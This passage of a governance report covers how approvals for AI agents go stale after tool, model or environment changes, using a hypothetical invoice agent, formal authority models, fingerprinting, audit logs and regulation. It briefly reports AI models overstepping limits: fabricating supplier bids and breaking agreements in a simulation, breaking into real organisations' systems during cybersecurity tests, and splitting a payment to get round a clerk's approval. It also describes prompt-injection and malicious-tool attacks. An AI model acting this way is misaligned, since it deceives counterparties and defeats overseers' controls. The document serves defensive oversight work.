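| Vercel AI SDK | The same by default; an optional setting reports any change | Test |
| VS Code | The old approval continues because it is tied to the tool's name | Source code |
| Claude Code | Permission rules match the tool's name | Documentation |
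| Claude Desktop | Unknown | Documentation |
| Cursor | Unknown | Documentation |
| mcp-scan | No warning, because it compared only the tool's description | Test |

The researchers could determine how six of the eight products behave, and none of the six asks for a new approval when a tool starts accepting a wider range of inputs. The documentation for the other two doesn't describe such a check. If someone approves a file-reading tool in one of these products, the approval may therefore be tied only to the tool's name and still apply after the tool changes. The makers may have updated their products since September.

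#### How often each rule asks for approval

A company could ask for a new approval after every change, but people who see too many requests stop reading them. Ameur and colleagues compared how many approvals different rules would have required for the tools in their sample:

| When the rule requires a new approval | Number of approvals |
|---|---|
| Any part of the tool's definition changes, including its description | 2,004 |
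| The input schema changes | 1,197 |
| The new version might accept something the old one did not (SchemaCaps) | 645 |
| An old request would stop working | 617 |

The last two rules require almost the same number of approvals, but for different changes. A compatibility rule would have required approval when old requests stopped working, but not for any of the 412 compatible changes that expanded what a tool could do. The SchemaCaps rule would have required approval for all 412 and let through updates that only restrict a tool. Browsers already use a similar rule when they disable an extension because an update adds a permission.

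These counts exclude 907 newly added tools, which need approval under every rule. The 645 approvals come to about 17 per server over 21 months, although the more active servers would need far more. The researchers haven't tested how many requests people would find unnecessary, or whether people would read them.

SchemaCaps needs fewer approvals partly because it ignores descriptions. Changes to descriptions and titles alone account for 807 of the 2,004 approvals under the strictest rule. Many of these changes are probably corrections or clearer wording, but a company that uses SchemaCaps still needs another check for instructions hidden in descriptions.

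The rule also needed correcting. In a test on artificial schemas, the version the researchers first submitted for review silently accepted 27 of 330 changes that widened a tool's authority. After they fixed two gaps, the rule accepted none of those changes and none of 333 in a second set. The same generator produced both sets, so the second may have the same blind spots as the first.

The researchers also staged some attacks, including one in which a malicious message told an agent to forward reports to an outside address. SchemaCaps blocked every attack that relied on a visible change to the schema, while the compatibility rule let them all through. A script, not a language model, played the agent and always obeyed the malicious message. This setup can test whether a rule blocks a request, but not how often a real agent would make one.

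In the last staged attack, the tool's behaviour changed while its schema stayed the same, and every rule failed. Such changes happen in practice. Postmark, an email delivery company, warned of a fake tool that used its name. The tool's author built up trust over 15 versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. An email tool can send a hidden copy without a new argument, so its schema can stay the same. If a tool runs on someone else's server, its behaviour can change without a new release.

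### Two updates to the invoice agent

Suppose the developer who maintains the invoice agent receives two tool updates on the same day.

The first update lets the "create payment" tool accept an optional email address and send a payment notice there, showing the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. Every old request still works, and the £500 and £10,000 limits still apply. But Mercer approved the tool with supplier emails turned off, and the record forbids the agent from sending email. A malicious invoice could now cause the agent to pay a genuine bill correctly but send the notice, including the supplier's bank details, to a stranger.

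The second update changes the tool that reads purchase orders. The old version accepted an order number and an optional request for the same supplier's earlier orders. The new version accepts only the order number. Some old requests would now fail, but the invoice agent never needs the earlier orders. The update makes the agent safer because a malicious email can no longer get it to retrieve a supplier's whole order history.

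| Rule | Payment tool can send notices | Order tool loses a search option |
|---|---|---|
| Old requests must still work | Accepts silently | Requires approval |
| Schema must stay identical | Requires approval | Requires approval |
| Tool must not accept anything new | Requires approval | Accepts silently |

The compatibility rule lets the harmful update through and stops the harmless one. Requiring an identical schema catches the harmful update but also interrupts someone over the harmless one. The last rule, which SchemaCaps uses, gives the best result here, but it wouldn't reveal whether the new order tool also sent a copy of each order to its maker. To find that out, the developer would have to inspect the code or monitor the tool's network traffic.

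### When a stronger model uses the same tools

A new model may be able to do much more with the same tools. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes BioPipelineBench, a test in which models that can run commands and install software carry out multi-step analyses of biological data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 19.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1%. An approver who looked only at the tools would have seen no difference between the three.

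The jump can be much larger. In another experiment, Anthropic measured how often models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. If a company had judged an agent safe because Opus 4.6 was bad at this, that judgement would no longer have held once someone switched the agent to Mythos Preview.

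A model's weakness can therefore act as a safeguard that nobody wrote down. Suppose the invoice agent's current model always prepares a single payment for a £740 invoice, which the clerk must approve. A stronger model, trying to pay suppliers on time, might work out that two payments of £370 would go through without waiting for the clerk. The payment service would accept both unless Mercer had also limited the total for each purchase order.

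A stronger model may also behave differently when it pursues a goal. In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, an agent runs a vending machine business for a year. It manages stock and prices, negotiates with suppliers and deals with customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017.59, while the previous best was $5,478.20, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Claude Opus 5 later reached an average of $11,182 in a run against rival agents, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The score alone would have made the new model look like a clear improvement. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show that Opus 5 would do the same in a real purchasing department, but a company that uses an agent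 to negotiate with suppliers would want to test for this behavior.

Newer models aren't better at everything. MCP-Atlas tests whether models can complete multi-step tasks with real MCP tools. Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at its maximum effort setting, slightly below Opus 4.5's 62.3%. At a lower setting, it scored 62.7%. A company that upgrades its model could therefore get an agent that is slightly worse at the job the company approved it for.

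Changing the provider can matter even if the new model performs identically, because invoices would then go to a different company's servers. Companies also often change several things at once. Between the first and second phases of Project Vend, an experiment in which a Claude model ran a real shop, Anthropic moved to newer models, rewrote the agent's instructions and gave it new tools. If an agent behaves differently after such an upgrade, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

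### When the surroundings are not what people think

In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that had built the tests knew about the misconfiguration.

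Anthropic had deliberately run the models without the safeguards it adds to its public versions, because it wanted to measure their full abilities. It accepts that this is safe only in a properly contained environment. The decision therefore depended on an assumption about the network that was false. If the connection had been open from the beginning, the decision was never sound, so "stale" isn't quite the right word. But as with a stale approval, people kept relying on a judgement whose basis didn't hold.

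The false assumption went unnoticed for months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and found three cases, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, from January. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic lists several precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them.

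The models' own reasoning didn't make up for the missing checks. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, after investigating more closely, Anthropic decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It concluded that they had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their task recklessly.

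Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of that test. Claude Mythos 5 continued even when Anthropic edited the evidence to make it more obvious that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

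In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models' rate is still too high to do without a check on the network.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these four incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model still took unauthorised actions, but nobody was mistaken about whether it had internet access.

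The invoice agent could be in a similar position after the supplier portal opens. If its instructions state that finance staff have checked every account in the register, the agent has little reason to doubt an account that a fraudster has just entered, so Ruth Ellison shouldn't expect it to notice. She could instead ask a colleague to change a dummy supplier's bank details through the portal and see whether anyone in finance has to approve the new account before the agent can pay it.

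## Deciding whether a change needs a new approval

Suppose Ruth Ellison's colleague changes the dummy supplier's bank details through the portal, and the payment service accepts the new account without anyone in finance having to check it. Ellison now knows that a fraudster could do the same with a real supplier's details. She has to decide whether the agent can keep paying invoices and whether David Mercer needs to approve it again.

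The company needs a procedure for sending Mercer the changes that matter and handling the rest without him. He might soon start signing without reading if he had to reconsider the agent after every change, but if he reviewed it only when the approval expired, the agent could run for months on outdated assumptions.

### From a change to a decision

First, someone has to notice the change, or a program has to detect it. Then Ellison or the program compares the agent and its surroundings with the approval record. There are four possible responses:

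| Response | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The approval already allows for this kind of change | A developer corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions |
| Narrow | Part of the approval no longer fits, but the rest does | Some suppliers start asking for deposits, so the agent sends those invoices to the clerk |
| Suspend | An assumption has failed, and nobody has judged the new risk | Suppliers can enter bank accounts that nobody has checked |
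| Ask again | The company wants the agent to do something outside its approval | Finance wants to raise the £500 limit to £800 |

Ellison can narrow or suspend the agent's authority herself. If she is too cautious, some suppliers get paid late. Only Mercer can widen the agent's authority, because he accepts the risk. He also has to agree before the agent restarts after a suspension.

For the portal, narrowing might be enough. If the payment service can refuse every account that has changed since the portal opened, the agent can safely keep paying the others. Otherwise, Ellison should suspend the agent.

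### A ceiling and a list of permitted changes

Zhang and Zhang turn this kind of decision into a formal model. It separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an approval still applies after a change and, if it does, how much the agent may do under it. An approval fixes three things from the start:

- the authority ceiling, *B*, which is the set of all effects the approval can ever allow;
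- the agent's starting authority, which can be all of *B* or only part of it;
- the *permitted-change list*, which Zhang and Zhang call the "transition envelope", and which names the kinds of change the approval may survive.

As the work changes, a person or program can propose a different level of authority for the agent. Let *Q* be the proposed authority and *P* the authority that the agent actually gets. Then

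*P = Q ∩ B*

The agent gets only the rights that are both in the proposal and under the ceiling. A proposal that only removes rights always takes effect. A proposal that adds a right, even if it removes another, also needs whatever evidence the approval requires. Only a new approval can replace *B*.

The system also checks every change since the approval began against the permitted-change list. If even one is not on the list, the system suspends the approval before the agent's next controlled action. The two checks work independently:

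| | Proposed authority is within the ceiling | Proposed authority goes beyond the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Every change is on the list | The approval continues | The approval continues, but the agent gets only the part within the ceiling |
| At least one change is not on the list | The system suspends the approval | The system suspends the approval |

The bottom-left case needs a new approval even though the agent can't do anything that Mercer hasn't allowed. Suppose a developer switches the invoice agent to another provider's model. The ceiling stays the same and still limits the possible harm, but Mercer approved a different model and has never seen evidence about how well this one reads invoices.

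The list has to stay fixed while the approval lasts. If it shrank whenever the agent gave up some authority, a change that was acceptable in January could count as a violation in March. If the agent could add to the list, the list would offer no protection.

### Why a change can't raise the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang prove what they call a non-amplification theorem. It concerns *protected effects*, meaning effects that the enforcement system is supposed to control, such as payments. For any action *a*, let Req(*a*) be the protected effects that the enforcement system understands the action to request, and let Eff(*a*) be the ones it really has. The theorem needs four assumptions:

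1. Protected effects happen only through actions that the enforcement system has checked and allowed.
2. An action never does more than the system understands it to request, so Eff(*a*) ⊆ Req(*a*).
3. All authority in use, including any that the agent passes to sub-agents, stays within a ceiling that someone has approved.
4. The agent can't alter the enforcement system.

If these hold, every protected effect falls within at least one approved ceiling, however often the agent changes.

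The proof takes a few lines. The system allows an action only if the agent's current authority covers the request, so Req(*a*) ⊆ *P*. Because *P = Q ∩ B*, everything in *P* is also in *B*. Adding the second assumption gives

Eff(*a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*

The first assumption rules out protected effects from anywhere else. The third extends the result to sub-agents, and the fourth ensures that the system makes these checks. The argument does not depend on the model, the instructions or the memory, so it still holds when they change.

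The proof is easy, but its assumptions are hard to meet. The first assumption fails if the invoice agent can also pay with a company card saved in a browser.

The second can fail without anyone noticing. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent with permission to edit files and run tests. Its software loads a new network service without notifying the enforcement system. The agent then runs a permitted test that sends its output to an outside server. The enforcement system applies its rules correctly but uses outdated information about the agent, so it allows the test every time, and any number of forbidden transmissions can get through.

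Even if all four assumptions hold, the theorem covers only individual effects, so the payment service must enforce the daily limit separately. The theorem also doesn't show that a payment was correct or that the agent did what the company wanted, and it doesn't rule out leaks through combinations of permitted actions.

### An update that lets the agent pay any account

Suppose an update to the "create payment" tool lets the invoice agent enter any bank account number. The update would allow payments of up to £500 to anyone, but the ceiling allows them only to registered suppliers. The overlap is still payments of up to £500 to registered suppliers, so the agent gains no new permissions.

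If a malicious email causes the agent to request a £320 payment to an unregistered account, the payment service rejects the request because it is outside *P*. The service would still allow a correct payment of £320 to the stationery supplier while the approval is in force.

Whether the approval remains valid after this update depends on the permitted-change list. If the list allows only tool updates that don't let the tool accept anything new, the system suspends the approval because this update isn't on the list. If Mercer carelessly allowed all "minor tool updates", the approval remains valid and only the ceiling stops the fraud. The list and the ceiling therefore each provide some protection against mistakes in the other.

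The ceiling gives no protection if the same update also moves the account check from the payment service into the agent's code. A malicious email or programming error could then affect the check, and the fourth assumption would no longer hold. The permitted-change list should therefore never include changes to the enforcement system.

The wording of the ceiling matters too. The invoice agent may pay "accounts in the supplier register", and suppliers can change the register through the portal, so the ceiling can grow to cover more accounts without a change in its wording or Mercer's approval. A safer ceiling would be "accounts that finance staff have checked", with the register showing who checked each account and when. Finance staff could still add suppliers, but the agent could not pay a new account entered through the portal until staff had checked it.

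### What a good record can earn

Under Zhang and Zhang's rule, a good record can't raise an agent's ceiling, but the agent can still earn more authority within it. Mercer could set the ceiling at £500 per payment but start the invoice agent with a limit of £100. After 200 correct payments, the limit would rise to £500. If those 200 payments turn out to be a poor guide to later ones, the agent still can't exceed the £500 per payment that Mercer accepted at the start.

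Now suppose the limit rises to £5,000 after 1,000 correct payments. A dishonest supplier could send small, genuine invoices until the limit rose, and then send a false one for £5,000. Zhang and Zhang prove that if the agent can meet every condition for promotion through its own activity, the approval does not guarantee any limit below the highest stage. Mercer would in effect have approved payments of £5,000 on the first day, even while the current limit was lower.

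A stricter guarantee needs a condition that the agent can't meet alone, such as an independent audit or a person's signature. If the rise from £100 to £500 requires Ellison's signature as well as 200 correct payments, the limit stays at £100 until she signs. This only works if she looks at independent evidence, because a summary written by the agent would let it influence its own promotion.

Agents also tend to gain authority and keep it, because their good records remain even when they no longer need the extra rights. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing rights that an agent hasn't used for a while. This reduces the harm from an ordinary mistake but not the worst-case harm, since the agent may be able to earn the rights back the same way it first got them.

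### Detecting changes with a fingerprint

A company has to detect a change before it can decide whether the change needs a new approval. One way is to take a *fingerprint* of the agent with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. The same data always gives the same string, and even a tiny edit gives a different one. The company can store the fingerprint of the approved agent and compare it with that of the running agent.

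*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) applies this to agents that use other agents' services. Before using a service, an agent records that it has read and accepted the terms. The record includes a fingerprint of the agent's model name, its list of tools, and settings that affect its reasoning, such as its main instructions. If the fingerprint changes, the agent has to consent again, because a different model might understand the same terms differently. The same applies if the terms change or the agent starts acting for a different person.

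An agent's consent to terms of service matters much less than a finance director's approval, but the same method can detect changes in both cases. Anumati also lets the service choose which changes end a consent. Kadaboina suggests that a financial service might ask for consent again after any change, while a low-stakes service might do so only when its own terms change.

The computation takes little time. On a laptop, hashing a policy with ten clauses took a median of 19 microseconds, while a typical call between agents over the internet takes 20 to 100 milliseconds. The measurements leave out network delays and signature checks. Kadaboina also used a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of events within set bounds. The checker allowed up to two changes to the agent and found no case in which an agent used a service after its fingerprint had changed.

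The model checking was done on the assumption that the fingerprint is accurate. In Anumati, the agent reports its own fingerprint, and the service cannot verify it. A company that runs its own agents can avoid this problem by having its deployment system calculate the fingerprint.

#### False alarms and missed changes

A fingerprint shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters. Adding a comma to the instructions changes the fingerprint as completely as telling the agent to ignore purchase orders. Kadaboina accepts that it is unclear which changes should count, and suggests a later version might compare the details.

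Too many unnecessary approval requests would make people careless. Kadaboina once built a system that asked people to accept a company's terms of service again whenever the terms changed. They spent a median of less than four seconds on that page. Mercer might spend longer reviewing an invoice agent, but probably not if he gets a request for every trivial edit.

Hidden changes are more dangerous. A provider might update a model without changing its name, or the operator of a remote tool might change its code. Neither change would alter the fingerprint. Anumati's fingerprint also leaves out the agent's memory contents and everything outside the agent, so it would not detect the supplier portal.

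Zhang and Zhang compare several rules for deciding when an approval stops applying:

| Rule | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Any change to the recorded state ends the approval | Stops the agent for many harmless changes |
| Only a change to the list of tools ends it | Misses changes to the task, instructions, sub-agents and enforcement |
| A person approves every action | Produces the most prompts |
| No change ends it | Lets an approval go stale without limit |

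A company can take separate fingerprints of the model, the instructions and each tool. An alert would then show which part had changed, and the company could apply a rule suited to that part. For tools, it could use SchemaCaps' rule and ask for approval only when a tool starts accepting something new.

To find hidden changes, the company can also test what the agent does. Each night, a script could give a test copy of the invoice agent the same 50 invoices, including some false ones, and compare the results with those from 1 December. If the agent accepts three false invoices that it used to reject, something has probably changed, even if every fingerprint matches. A language model's output can vary from run to run, so the script should repeat any test that gives a surprising result before raising an alarm.

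### Working out which changes matter

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* takes a more selective approach, linking the agent's authority to the evidence that supports it, and each piece of evidence to the conditions under which it applies. When something changes, a program follows these links to find what the change might affect, then checks what it actually affects.

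The paper sorts changes into three groups. The examples here apply them to the invoice agent:

| Group | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The change doesn't affect what the agent may do | The company's bank balance falls | Some payments may fail, but the agent's authority stays the same |
| The change affects a decision but not the agent's overall authority | The clerk withdraws consent to a £740 payment | The system reconsiders that payment |
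| The change alters the agent's overall authority | The company switches to a model that it hasn't tested | The agent loses some rights until the company has new evidence |

The size of a change doesn't determine its group. A large fall in the bank balance may be irrelevant, while a small change to who can edit the supplier register may remove the reason for trusting every payment.

In one of the paper's examples, a trading agent switches to a less tested model. The earlier test results are still accurate, but only for the old model. If no other evidence supports the new one, the agent can keep analysing investments and making recommendations, but it can't place orders. A more risk-tolerant trader might let it place simulated orders, or real ones with a person's approval. Similarly, the invoice agent could keep matching invoices after a model change while the clerk approves every payment.

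Zhang and Zhang's model would instead suspend the whole approval if the new model was not on the permitted-change list. Narrowing the approval keeps the useful, low-risk work going, but someone has to decide in advance which rights each piece of evidence supports. If nobody has, suspension is safer.

The agent may already have actions waiting when its authority changes. The paper therefore numbers each version of the agent's authority and attaches the number to every action the system allows. In one example, a trading system allows an order under version 41 and queues it. The agent's trading limit then falls, which creates version 42, and the system refuses the old order. The number goes up only when the authority changes, so irrelevant events don't cancel queued work.

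The paper reports tests of a prototype in a simulated trading system. They cover a model change, a market disruption, an irrelevant change and an outdated order, which the prototype stopped before it reached the simulated broker. They don't cover changes in the middle group. They also don't show how often the program would miss an important change in a real company, because the researcher had already written down the links it used. If nobody records that the invoice agent's approval depends on finance staff checking bank details, the program can't connect the portal to the agent.

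### Singapore's triggers and review levels

Few companies have software like this, but they can start with rules that people apply. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes start a review, and it lists four kinds of trigger: technical (such as updates to models and tools), environmental (such as changes in the business), performance (unusual or worse behaviour by the agent) and regulatory (new compliance requirements). Similar events can lead to a new authorization for a US federal system. The performance trigger is especially useful for agents because it can reveal a change that nobody announced.

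IMDA also recommends matching the review to the risk:

| Change | IMDA's examples | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Refinements to prompts | May follow a lighter process |
| Material | Model updates, changes to autonomy | May need a full governance review |
| Critical | Changes that affect high-stakes decisions | May need an immediate new risk assessment |

The first row needs care because prompt edits vary in risk. Rewording "check the order number" as "always check the order number" is minor, but telling the agent to treat payment reminders as invoices is much riskier. A reviewer should judge an edit by what it could make the agent do, not by which file it is in or how many words it changes.

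GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, applied a similar idea when it introduced coding agents. In an IMDA case study, GovTech describes starting with Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025 and adding Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and only on non-critical systems with limited access to data. The agents could not connect to any MCP servers.

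During this phase, GovTech set up central logging and a list of approved MCP servers, which developers could reach only from an isolated environment. It also attacked its own safeguards to test them. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published the account. GovTech planned to let developers in other government agencies use the agents, and then outside contractors. It also planned to add MCP servers gradually, starting with one for the design tool Figma, with others, such as one for the code-hosting service GitLab, to follow according to demand and risk.

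This approach let developers start using the agents before GovTech had finished preparing for riskier features, and it meant there were fewer possible causes if something went wrong. GovTech reports practical lessons, such as simplifying an isolated environment that was hard to use, but gives no figures for incidents or errors. The case study shows how an organisation can allow new tools in stages, but not how much safer this is than allowing them all at once.

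### Changes agreed in advance

A company can avoid repeated approvals by agreeing on some future changes at the start. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell the device.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes; the methods for developing, testing and introducing them; and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance also explains which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

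For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify how to test each new version and the accuracy it must reach. The plan would not cover a later change to make the software look for tumours too.

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea. Before selling a high-risk AI system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A new assessment is required after a *substantial modification*, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A change that the provider planned and assessed from the start therefore needs no new assessment. Sysart, a consultancy, accordingly suggests that providers treat changes within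 the documented limits as already approved.

These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates, given in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), are 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

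Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly. This spares companies from reassessing every old system, but it also gives them a reason to delay improvements that might bring a system under the rules.

It is still hard to tell exactly what counts as a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a think tank report from June 2026, notes that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject. datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that a company other than the provider can take on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. A company that buys a recruitment agent and rebuilds how it ranks applicants might therefore become responsible for much more than it expected.

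Paying invoices is not one of the high-risk areas that Legal 500 lists, and the invoice agent is not a medical device. But Mercer could still borrow the idea of agreeing on changes in advance. His approval record doesn't yet include a permitted-change list, so he would have to add one and sign it. Following the FDA's three parts, it might look like this:

| Permitted change | Test before it goes live | Why the risk stays acceptable |
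|---|---|---|
| Rewording an instruction without adding a task | Same decisions on 200 stored invoices, including 20 false ones | The payment service still checks every account and limit |
| A tool update that accepts nothing new | Comparison of accepted inputs; check for new network traffic | The tool can't reach new data or take new actions |
| Supporting another invoice layout | Correct amounts on 50 invoices in that layout | Ordinary code still compares each invoice with its order |

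Model updates should stay off this list, since a stronger model may find new ways to use the same tools. A perfect score on 200 test invoices wouldn't rule out problems, because the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would still extend to about 1.8%, or one invoice in 55.

Permitted changes can be harmful in combination. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that gains a new software component and later a new configuration. Each change is acceptable, but together they open a connection to the internet. They describe this as the main problem their model leaves open. The company can reduce the risk by comparing each new version with the one Mercer approved, rather than the previous night's version, and by asking for a full review after, say, ten permitted changes.

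### Expiry dates, triggers and continuous checks

A company can decide when to look for changes in three main ways, and each has gaps:

| Method | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Anything that happens before the date | Regular reviews, even when nothing has changed |
| Event trigger | Events that nobody reports or connects to the agent | Writing the list and training people to use it |
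| Continuous check | Anything that the program doesn't measure | Building the checks and dealing with false alarms |

With an expiry date, the company doesn't have to predict what will change. But if changes happen at random times and Mercer reviews the agent every six months, an important change will go unreviewed for three months on average. Monthly reviews would cut this to about two weeks. If each review takes eight hours of staff time, though, the yearly total would rise from 16 hours to 96, and people might pay less attention to each review.

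Event triggers can be much faster. If the developer has to tell Ellison before adding a tool, she can consider it before the agent uses it. But the person making the change may not know the agent exists. The team that built the supplier portal was probably thinking about suppliers' convenience, not about an AI agent in accounts payable.

Continuous checks work best for things that a computer can compare, such as permissions and tool versions. Some of these checks can run before every action. Surapani and colleagues favour deciding on each tool call separately over trusting an agent broadly at the start. Checking each call would stop a payment to an unregistered account, but it would allow one to a fraudster whose account is in the register, because the payment would follow the rules even though there was no longer a reason to trust the register.

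False alarms can also be disruptive if every alert stops the agent. Kadaboina notes that an immediate stop could interrupt long tasks and suggests a grace period in which an agent finishes what it has started but begins nothing new. That might be reasonable after a change to the wording of an instruction, but it would be a bad idea after a change to the account checks, because the payments already in the queue might be fraudulent.

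If the portal opened on 10 February, the expiry date would not have prompted a review until the approval ended on 31 May, 110 days later. The nightly script would have found nothing because the agent itself had not changed. A trigger could have caught the problem before the portal opened, but only if the portal team knew to tell Ellison. The company should therefore list the invoice agent in the supplier register's documentation, along with the rule that nobody may change who can edit bank details without asking her first.

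## How the records support later assurance

Suppose nobody tells Ruth Ellison about the supplier portal, and the portal fraud succeeds. On 24 February 2027, the invoice agent pays £480 into a fraudster's account, and the clerk notices nothing wrong the next morning. In April the real supplier rings to ask for its money, and the company appoints an investigator who had no part in approving or running the agent.

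### From the payment back to the owner

The investigator starts with the payment and works backwards. Each step needs a different record.

| Step | Record needed | What it shows here | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Payment service's log | The agent paid £480 at 11:42 on 24 February, after every check passed | Who or what asked for the payment |
| Credential | List of credentials issued, with their rights and dates | The credential belonged to the agent alone and allowed payments of up to £500 | Whether the agent used its own rights or someone else's |
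| Agent version | Saved copies of the instructions, code and tool list, with the model version | Nothing had changed since 1 December | Whether this was the agent that David Mercer approved |
| Approval in force | Dated versions of the approval record | The agent could pay accounts in the supplier register | Which limits applied that day |
| Approver | Signature, and the list of who may commit how much | Mercer signed and may commit up to £50,000 | Whether the approver had enough authority |
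| Risk judgement | The assessment, with its evidence and assumptions | Mercer assumed that finance staff check every bank account | Whether anyone had considered this kind of fraud |
| Owner | History of owners and handovers | Ellison owned the agent that day | Who should have been watching, and whom to ask |

The investigator finds nothing wrong until the risk judgement, which assumed that bank accounts were checked. The approval record doesn't list those checks among the controls it relies on, so the investigator has to find the assumption in Mercer's notes from November. The agent's logs can't show that the assumption later failed, so the investigator also needs the supplier register's history, which shows that someone changed the account through the portal.

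*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for the trail of information from the source data, through what the agent retrieved, inferred and decided, to the action and its effects. The trail includes an entry for each handoff between agents. The table above mostly traces authority. The investigator needs both trails here because the false bank details came in through the data, while the agent's authority stayed the same.

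### Permitted, approved and reasonable

The investigator has to determine whether the company's systems permitted the payment, whether someone with enough authority approved that permission, and whether the approval was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

A complete log can answer the first question but not the other two. Here are three possible histories of the £480 payment:

| What happened | Did the systems permit it? | Did someone properly approve the permission? | Was the approval reasonable? |
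|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer approved a £500 limit, believing correctly that staff checked every account. The portal opened later | Yes | Yes | Yes, when he gave it |
| Mercer approved a £300 limit, but an administrator entered £500 | Yes | No | The £300 limit may have been |
| Mercer approved a £500 limit after Ellison warned him that nobody checked new accounts | Yes | Yes | No |

The payment service would write the same log entry in all three cases: £480, registered account, order matched, within the limit, paid. To tell the first two apart, the investigator needs the approval record. To tell the first from the third, the investigator needs to know what Ellison told Mercer. Firms with no formal process for approving AI, like those the FCA found, would struggle to establish which case had occurred.

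Hindsight can also distort the answer to the third question. After a fraud, relying on finance staff to check accounts may look careless, even if they had done it reliably for years. Mercer's file should therefore include the test results he saw, the objections people raised and his reasons for going ahead.

A reasonable approval in December doesn't settle whether it was reasonable to keep the agent running in late February. If the portal team had emailed Ellison on 3 February and she had ignored the message, the investigator would have to ask why.

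### Keeping records that people can trust

The investigator needs to see the records as they were on 24 February. If Mercer lowered the limit to £300 in March and someone overwrote the old figure, the £480 payment would look like a breach. The company should therefore save each version of the approval record with its start and end dates. It should also save the full text of the agent's instructions, because a fingerprint can show that they changed but not the earlier wording.

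Accurate clocks matter when events are close together. In the earlier office-chair example, the clerk withdrew consent at 10:06 and the agent tried the payment again at 10:07. If the payment service's clock were two minutes slow, it would log the second attempt at 10:05, before the withdrawal. All the systems should therefore synchronise their clocks with the same source.

The agent shouldn't write the main record of its own actions. The payment service should log each payment, and the agent's account should have no right to change or delete the log. IMDA recommends making it impossible to delete records of an agent's failures.

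The agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping. IMDA describes tests by Google and Singapore government agencies in which an agent helped people apply for social assistance. In many cases, it included personal details that the application didn't need. Its reasoning sometimes described these details as relevant and sometimes stated that it had to pass on everything it had received. This helped the testers see how to write more specific instructions. But a model's stated reasons can be misleading, as Anthropic found when it investigated its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

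The company also has to decide how long to keep its records. The invoice agent may keep payment status in memory for only 90 days, so by 25 May its memory of the fraudulent payment would be gone. If suppliers can dispute a payment for several years, the company needs to keep the payment log, the approval record and the risk assessment for that long. When the company retires an agent, it should save these records before it closes the account and deletes the memory.

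### What signed and chained logs prove

A company can make changes to a log easier to detect by chaining its entries with a hash function, the same tool that produces an agent's fingerprint. Each entry gets a fingerprint calculated from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)*

Here *eₙ* is the new entry, *hₙ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint and *H* is the hash function.

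Suppose the log for 24 February has 50 entries, and someone later changes the bank account in entry 31. When the investigator recalculates the chain, the fingerprints from entry 31 to entry 50 no longer match the stored ones. Deleting an entry from the middle also breaks the chain.

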